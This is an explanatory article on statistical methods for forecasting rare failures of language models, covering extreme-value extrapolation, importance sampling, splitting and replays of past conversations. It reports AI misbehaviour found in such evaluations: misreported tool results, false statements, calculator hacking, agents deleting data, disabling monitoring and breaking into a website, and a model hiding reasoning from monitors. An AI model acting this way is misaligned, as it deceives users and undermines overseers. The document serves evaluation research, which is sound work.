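Testers can calculate the probability of a specific bad reply without waiting for the model to produce it. They multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the reply's tokens. If the reply has 12 tokens and the model would pick each of them 30% of the time, the probability of the whole reply is 0.3¹², or about 1 in 1.9 million. Testers would need to sample about 5.6 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once, but they can calculate its probability with a single pass of the model over the text.

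This covers only one wording, and a model can give the same bad advice in thousands of ways. Jones and colleagues therefore used three measures. Two take little compute. The first is the probability of one fixed sentence that contains a dangerous fact, and the second is the probability of that sentence's key word once the model has written everything before it. The third is the share of sampled replies that contain the key word. It is closer to what matters in public use, but it takes hundreds of replies per input.

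### Extending the line

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate once-in-a-century floods, describes the highest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. With the Gumbel shape, the share of draws above a high value shrinks exponentially as that value rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line.

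Jones and colleagues assume this shape for a transformed version of the elicitation probability *p*, which they call the elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. They justify the Gumbel shape by analogy with the smooth fall in a model's prediction error with more training. The analogy is loose, so the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence.

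If *S*(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the straight line is

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only 1 input in *n* exceeds. Then log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, which gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

(Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* in this last step, which looks like a slip, since it doesn't follow from the step before.)

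They find *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Among 1,000 inputs, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. They fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares, read off the score for a larger *n* and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. These two points give *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −19.5.

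| Inputs | −log *p* of the worst input | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in inputs, which means that −log *p* falls by a third each time.

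Jones and colleagues use the line for two other forecasts. The first is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about 1 input in 2.6 million would have a probability above 10%. The second is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every input once. Averaging the probabilities of all the inputs along the line gives about 1.3 failures per million interactions. At that rate, 100,000 interactions have a 12% chance of at least one failure, although the worst input contributes only 1.7%.

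The estimate of 1.3 per million is much more specific than the "below 3 in 1,000" that the rule of three gives for the same test. But about 90% of the estimated rate comes from inputs rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 inputs includes hardly any of those, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the line continues.

### How well the forecasts did

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used the machine-written requests described earlier, which covered 19 dangerous substances. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared it with the true values for 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline was a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test inputs, so it extrapolated from typical inputs instead of the worst ones.

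Forecast errors are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The average error for the probability of the worst input was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the baseline.

| Forecast | Average miss, line through the ten highest scores | Average miss, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst input | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 240 |
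| Share of inputs above a threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | about 20 | about 330 |

The line's forecast of the worst input was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. These misses are partly unavoidable, because the worst of 50,000 inputs varies from one set to the next.

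The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the bell curve's 72%. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the line errs on the cautious side. Going from 100 test inputs to 1,000 also cut the line's average error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the bell curve.

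These results are based on the probability of one fixed sentence or word. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 inputs and counted those containing the key word. Forecasts for the worst input were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But 500 replies can't reliably detect a failure that occurs much less than once in 500 replies, so this check covers only fairly common failures.

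They also tested whether standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no test instruction had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. This advantage is small, and the researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

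The models in the main experiment were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. All date from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced them several times since. Newer models may refuse more consistently, which would make the probabilities smaller and require forecasts to extrapolate further.

#### Where the line can go wrong

Jones and colleagues assume that public inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and forecast only the effect of having more of them. Their inputs were synthetic, written by one model from one set of instructions, so they probably vary less than real people's requests. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would break the assumption altogether.

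The largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many inputs as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because ChatGPT receives 3 billion messages a day, which is 3 million times the size of a 1,000-input test.

Extrapolating also magnifies small errors. In the worked example, the worst of the 1,000 test inputs had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the forecast for 100,000 inputs was 1.7%. If that probability were 1 in 20,000, the forecast would be 0.6%, and if it were 1 in 5,000, the forecast would be 3.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the worst few inputs in any test are there by chance.

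The most serious weakness is that the line can only predict failures that the test inputs nearly cause. Suppose that 1 input in 50,000 contains an unusual feature that always triggers a failure, and that all other inputs follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 2% chance of including the feature. If it doesn't, the feature has no effect on the ten highest scores, and the forecast is 1.3 failures per million when the true rate is about 21. The forecast therefore works much better for scattered faults, in which many inputs have a small chance of failing, than for concentrated ones.

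### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Measuring the probability of a whole kind of bad reply, rather than of one specific sentence, normally takes many samples. If an input draws a bad reply 1 time in 10,000, a tester needs about a million replies to estimate the rate to within 10%. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. The tester samples from a source in which the rare event is common, then weights each result to correct for the change of source.

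Suppose the tester has an altered copy of the model that gives the bad reply half the time. Among 100 replies from the copy, about 50 will be bad. Each of them was 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In general, the estimate is the average, over all sampled replies *x*, of

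*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the reply under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the copy. In this ideal case, 100 replies are as precise as a million ordinary ones.

The saving shrinks quickly if the copy fails in a different way from the original. Suppose the original gives bad reply X 1 time in 100,000 and bad reply Y 9 times in 100,000, so it fails 1 time in 10,000 overall. The copy gives X half the time but Y only 1 time in 1,000. A sample of 100 replies from the copy has a 90% chance of containing no Y, and the estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. If one Y does turn up, the estimate is about nine times too high. The average estimate over many samples is still right, but a developer usually draws only one sample.

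#### Rare words from small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, brought this problem to language models. They gave three tiny models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code, and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. Each estimation method they tested could use about 65,000 model calls per estimate, and they measured the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs.

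Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and weighted them by how often they would occur by chance. On the largest of the three models, its better version had a typical error of about a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 14 for always guessing the same number. The estimates that use fewer calls are much rougher, so the comparison with 4.3 billion calls overstates their advantage.

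Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the model's internal values for about 65,000 inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the more than 4 billion resulting artificial records would lead to the target token. The method did worse than importance sampling because the two parts aren't really independent.

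Wu and Hilton still consider such methods promising, because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is too hard to find. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find an input that leads to a given output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the hash function's results as random.

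Their experiments covered single tokens and text made of independently drawn tokens. They acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long replies or actions in the world.

#### Harmful replies to a single request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole replies. They make the altered copy by adjusting the model's internal values so that it refuses less often. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They then choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

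They tested five small open models on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and another model judged the replies. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure that rare.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1 time in 10,000. They left out requests that produced no failures in those 10,000 replies. Their smallest estimates, down to about 1 in 200 billion, are too small to check by ordinary sampling.

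Small changes in wording had large effects. A separate model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a developer needs to test many wordings to learn how a model will treat a topic.

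The estimates can replace the fixed sentences in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst probability among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and both apparently contained rewordings of the same requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well forecasts would work for a group a thousand times larger or for new topics.

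The altered copy also produces examples of the bad replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how likely a rare event is from exploring what such events look like, and a developer who wants to fix the model needs both. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have.

#### "Five-nines" reliability

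In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) look for failures in models that almost always answer correctly. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or 1 failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 10 million inputs.

Researchers used nine templates for school maths problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures were heavily concentrated in certain versions. In one template, 82% of the mistakes made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. Testers who know this can use versions with 2/7 much more often and give each of those mistakes less weight.

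The researchers find such weak spots automatically with the cross-entropy method. It starts by sampling problems evenly, then in each later round favors the values that appeared in the previous round's failures. After ten rounds, importance sampling estimates the failure rate over all versions of the problem.

The headline saving, a factor of 156 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, is an outlier. Across 17 model-template combinations in one of the main settings, the median saving was about 4.6 and the second largest was 17. In some cases the method saved nothing. Savings were largest when failures were rarest and most concentrated.

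These figures are also for a model that answers each problem up to 24 times and takes the majority answer. Voting removes occasional mistakes, which makes the problems the model consistently gets wrong easier to find. For the same Gemini template, the saving fell from 156 to about 1 when the model voted among 4 answers instead of 16. Chatbot users normally get one answer, so they also see the occasional mistakes, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well in that setting.

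Still, the measurements showed differences between models that ordinary benchmarks can't detect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

### When the test contains no failure at all

The search that Kim and colleagues use can't start until ordinary sampling has found at least one failure. If a round finds none, the next round samples evenly again. Similarly, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and then returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

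Splitting, the method that Parulekar and Liu adapt, breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model writes an absurdly long reply. The developer sends 200 prompts, keeps the 20 that drew the longest replies, and makes small changes to those until there are 200 prompts whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of the 20. The developer then repeats the process with the new prompts. If 40 of the 200 replies exceed the target length after five such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 1 in 500,000. The whole search takes about 1,200 replies if every change works the first time, while ordinary random testing would take 1.5 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reply that long.

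In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting with as few as 200 replies to estimate how likely GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are to answer at excessive length. The method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it. But the prompts are token strings generated by a fixed random procedure, and changing that procedure changes the result. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities allow controlled comparisons between models but do not estimate how often overlong replies occur in public use.

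The best estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu found that their splitting method usually beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on small models when both errors counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it, despite more false alarms.

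### Naming the failure and scoring it

Splitting works on reply length because length rises gradually towards the target. Dangerous advice has no such obvious scale, so a developer needs a judge to grade it. When the failure is rare, most of the replies a judge flags can be false alarms, as with the graders that check public traffic. Drawing more replies would measure the share of flagged replies more precisely, but it would not show how many of them are real failures.

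Errors of this kind may have affected one of the most striking results from Angell and colleagues. Their judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply as harmful for 1.6% of requests, and at least one of 10,000 replies for 74% of requests. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. The actual false alarm rate was probably lower, because the same judge flagged replies from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 18% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might cause harm that a judge doesn't notice.

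The maths problems that Kim and colleagues used avoid this difficulty, since each has one correct number. Searching for a key word is less reliable, because a reply can contain the word while warning against the danger, or describe the danger without using the word. Somebody has to choose the score before the first measurement. None of these methods could have forecast calculator hacking, because nobody at OpenAI could have chosen a score for it before noticing it.

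## Can replaying past conversations stand in for public use?

OpenAI tests unreleased models by replaying past conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent public conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, on software as close as possible to what will serve the public.
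3. Run an automated audit on the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before.
4. Add any such kinds to the list of known failures, freeze the grading instructions for each failure and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The replay stops after one reply. The user wrote the next message in response to the old model, so it may not fit the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

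The researchers tested the method on the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that write out their reasoning before they answer. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates before they looked at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

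### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate the graders later found in public use. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 turns. The last column applies the detection formula to the public rates.

| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found in public use | GPT-5.2 in public use | Chance that 10,000 turns show GPT-5.4 doing it |
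|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | over 99.99% |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | over 99.99% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 | over 99.99% |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 98% |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 97% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 80% |
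| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 37% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 31% |

If 10,000 test turns were independent and resembled public traffic, they would show 15 or 16 of the 20 failures at least once. Only four, all forms of dishonesty, would almost certainly appear ten times or more.

A test of that size also can't reliably detect that a model has got worse. The rate of hateful content more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 10,000 turns, that is a rise from about two cases to about four, but GPT-5.2 would produce four or more in 11% of such tests.

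Williams and colleagues tested whether replays can predict if a failure will become more or less common, and compared them with OpenAI's older test set. The older set consists of real messages that made earlier models fail, and it covers nine of the 20 failures. Over three releases, the public rates of these nine failures changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the older set did so in 7.

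Three of the older set's six mistakes concern extremist content. The set found no failures of this kind in any of the four models, so it predicted no change each time. The replays got all three right, but on very little data, since a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 is two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, the replays got 9 of 10 right and the older set 7. In the 14 cases where the public rate changed by less, the replays got 8 right and the older set 9. The replays are probably better at catching large changes, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

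### The guess that nothing changes

The cheapest forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replays would beat this guess, and the results gave no support for that. They scored each forecast *p* against the *K* failures found in *N* public turns with the penalty

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is larger the less probable the forecast made the outcome. The replays had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 failures, but their average penalty was higher.

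If neither method were better, the difference between their penalties on each failure would be equally likely to favour either one. The researchers therefore recalculated the average difference for every possible combination of plus and minus signs, about a million. In 66% of these combinations, the replays did at least as well as in the actual results (*p* = 0.66).

A few kinds of failure determine this result. The replays' largest losses were on false statements of fact, which they forecast at well under half the actual rate, and on calculator hacking. Their gain on misreported tool results, whose threefold rise they forecast almost exactly, was nearly as large as their loss on false statements.

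Many of GPT-5.4's rates were also close to GPT-5.2's, which made a guess of no change hard to beat. The replays came closer than that guess in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but the developer learns which rates changed only after the release and has just the forecasts before then. The forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's public rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight cases, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three, the replays had pointed to a fall, but harassment, false statements of fact and calculator hacking became more common.

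#### Corrections after the fact

The researchers published their predictions in advance but revised them twice. In April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts. After looking at the outcomes, they found two errors in the comparison. A programming mistake had made the older test set look worse than it was, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

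| Forecasts | Failures on which replays beat "same as last model" | *p* | Failures on which replays beat the older test set | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after the release but before the team saw outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the team saw outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

To their credit, the researchers published both corrections even though these made their own method look worse. They also caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and these didn't beat either rival at the usual 5% level.

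### Environment and inputs

A replay can misestimate a new model's failure rate because the software differs from what the public uses, or because people send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own public conversations. The model and the inputs were the same as in public use, so any difference in the failure rate came from the software. The original forecast used the same replay software but had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between it and this replay came from the inputs.

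Most of the largest errors came from the replay software. The calculator hacking forecast was 21 times too low, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the replay environment. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. If the replay environment had matched ChatGPT's exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

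The two kinds of error can also partly cancel. If the software makes a failure look half as common as it is and the old inputs make it look three times as common, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5. A good forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good too.

Changes in the inputs mattered less, but they are harder to fix. The rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation comes from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's standing instructions. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations would help.

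OpenAI has since switched to comparing replays from two models. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its July release, it replayed conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and used the difference to forecast how failure rates would change. If the software makes a failure look 20 times too rare in both replays, the ratio between them is still right. The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With about 20 kinds of failure, that rule can flag one or two changes that aren't real.

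OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 to measure the error due to the replay software. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misconduct. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against public use, because it had changed the software too much in between. That check is the method's fifth step, and it makes the method more trustworthy than an ordinary test.

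### Can the model tell?

Williams and colleagues also checked whether models recognise replays as tests and misbehave less because of it. They compared GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in replays and in ordinary tests of coding, maths, cheating and deception. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, and had other monitors read the model's reasoning.

| Measure | Real ChatGPT traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary tests |
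|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in skill tests |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the reply | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The copy seems to have recognised ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it classified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

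The figures show that GPT-5.2 called replayed and real conversations tests about equally often. That is narrower than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that a model in a replay "doesn't realize it's being tested". GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. The figures don't cover forecasts, in which a new model continues conversations containing an older model's replies. The new model might notice the change of style.

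### Replaying agents

Replays are harder when a model takes actions as well as writing text. An agent's tool calls read or modify files and websites that have changed since the original run. An unreleased model acting on live systems could also do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools by making up a result for each call.

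The researchers tried this on 120,000 coding runs that OpenAI employees had started with GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge model saw the real ending of a run next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

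Simulated tools might fool the judge and still return different results from real ones. The original run helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did.

OpenAI used the same approach to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The simulated endings fooled a judge 42% of the time. The replays predicted that serious oversteps, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, though still at low rates. When employees used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inputs were closer to the real ones than they usually would be.

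Other companies simulate the tools too. *Screen Before You Serve* (September 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release. In these tests, tools that would change a customer's account return made-up results. Nubank runs the simulations in batches of 100, and they caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. A batch of 100 with no failures only rules out failures more common than about 3 in 100, so Nubank uses the simulations to catch common faults and then evaluates the agents on live traffic.

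### Graders that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders use the model's written reasoning to detect misconduct. For example, they label a response "fabricated facts" when the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the model doesn't write down its doubts, the grader has much less evidence.

This problem has become more pressing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. But Astra also did better in tests that judge a model's actions.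 For example, it never tried to get around a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs.

Using the same grader before and after the release also hides some of the grader's mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5 good replies in every 100,000, the forecast and the public rate will both be 5 per 100,000 even if the model never fails. A close match shows that the method can predict what the grader will flag, but someone still has to check the grader against human judgement.

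### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's conversations because they are private. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a possible substitute, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats. The published dataset contains a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat replays were right 64% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

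Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. In their study, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the public rate. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in the replays as in public use, although the replayed conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Old messages can therefore reveal a new failure if ordinary requests trigger it and the replay gives the new model its tools.

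WildChat is less useful for predicting how agents behave, because its conversations are short and rarely use tools. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six failures closest to agent work than for the others. Larger errors for these failures are plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misconduct, which include those six.

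Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty became about three times worse.

Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, covered 11 of the same models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high or because Petri's scores mostly reflect common faults. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's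 models.

Newer public data would help, but it is hard to get. The larger WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in the dataset's later traffic that don't look like people chatting, and uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI gives a lower limit for its method of about 1 failure in 200,000 messages, which corresponds to a single reply in a sample of 200,000. The audit can reliably identify a new kind of failure only if it is more common, about 1 in 35,000 under the registered assumptions. The researchers give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which is far below both limits. For such failures, they suggest importance sampling, which replays risky conversations more often.

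Even a larger sample of GPT-5.2's conversations would contain only requests for things that people thought GPT-5.2 could do. People will ask a more capable model for other things, and when a developer adds a new tool, hardly any past messages will call for it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works after such a jump in capabilities.

The replays also cover only part of today's use. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who haven't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well discuss their most sensitive problems in temporary chats.

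Replays can also miss failures that build up slowly. The old model wrote all the replies before the last message, so a replay can't show the new model leading a user astray over 50 turns. The forecast for replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot was 10.6 per 100,000, but the graders found 32.1 per 100,000 in public use. This limitation could be one reason for the difference, although at least part of the error must come from the software.

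Replaying past conversations also depends on earlier public use. The conversations come from millions of people who talked to earlier models, some of whom ran into those models' failures. A company launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay. An established company can catch some of a new model's common failures before users encounter them, but it has to collect new conversations whenever people start using its models differently.

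Unusual situations are the hardest to cover with replays. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reports that very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark were central to the incident. It later built a test from the hardest of these problems and planted forbidden shortcuts in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, attacked the shortcuts in 55% of runs. Using replays of coding work, OpenAI had correctly predicted that this model would overstep more often than GPT-5.5, but the rate it predicted was low because employees' everyday coding rarely involves a nearly impossible hacking problem.
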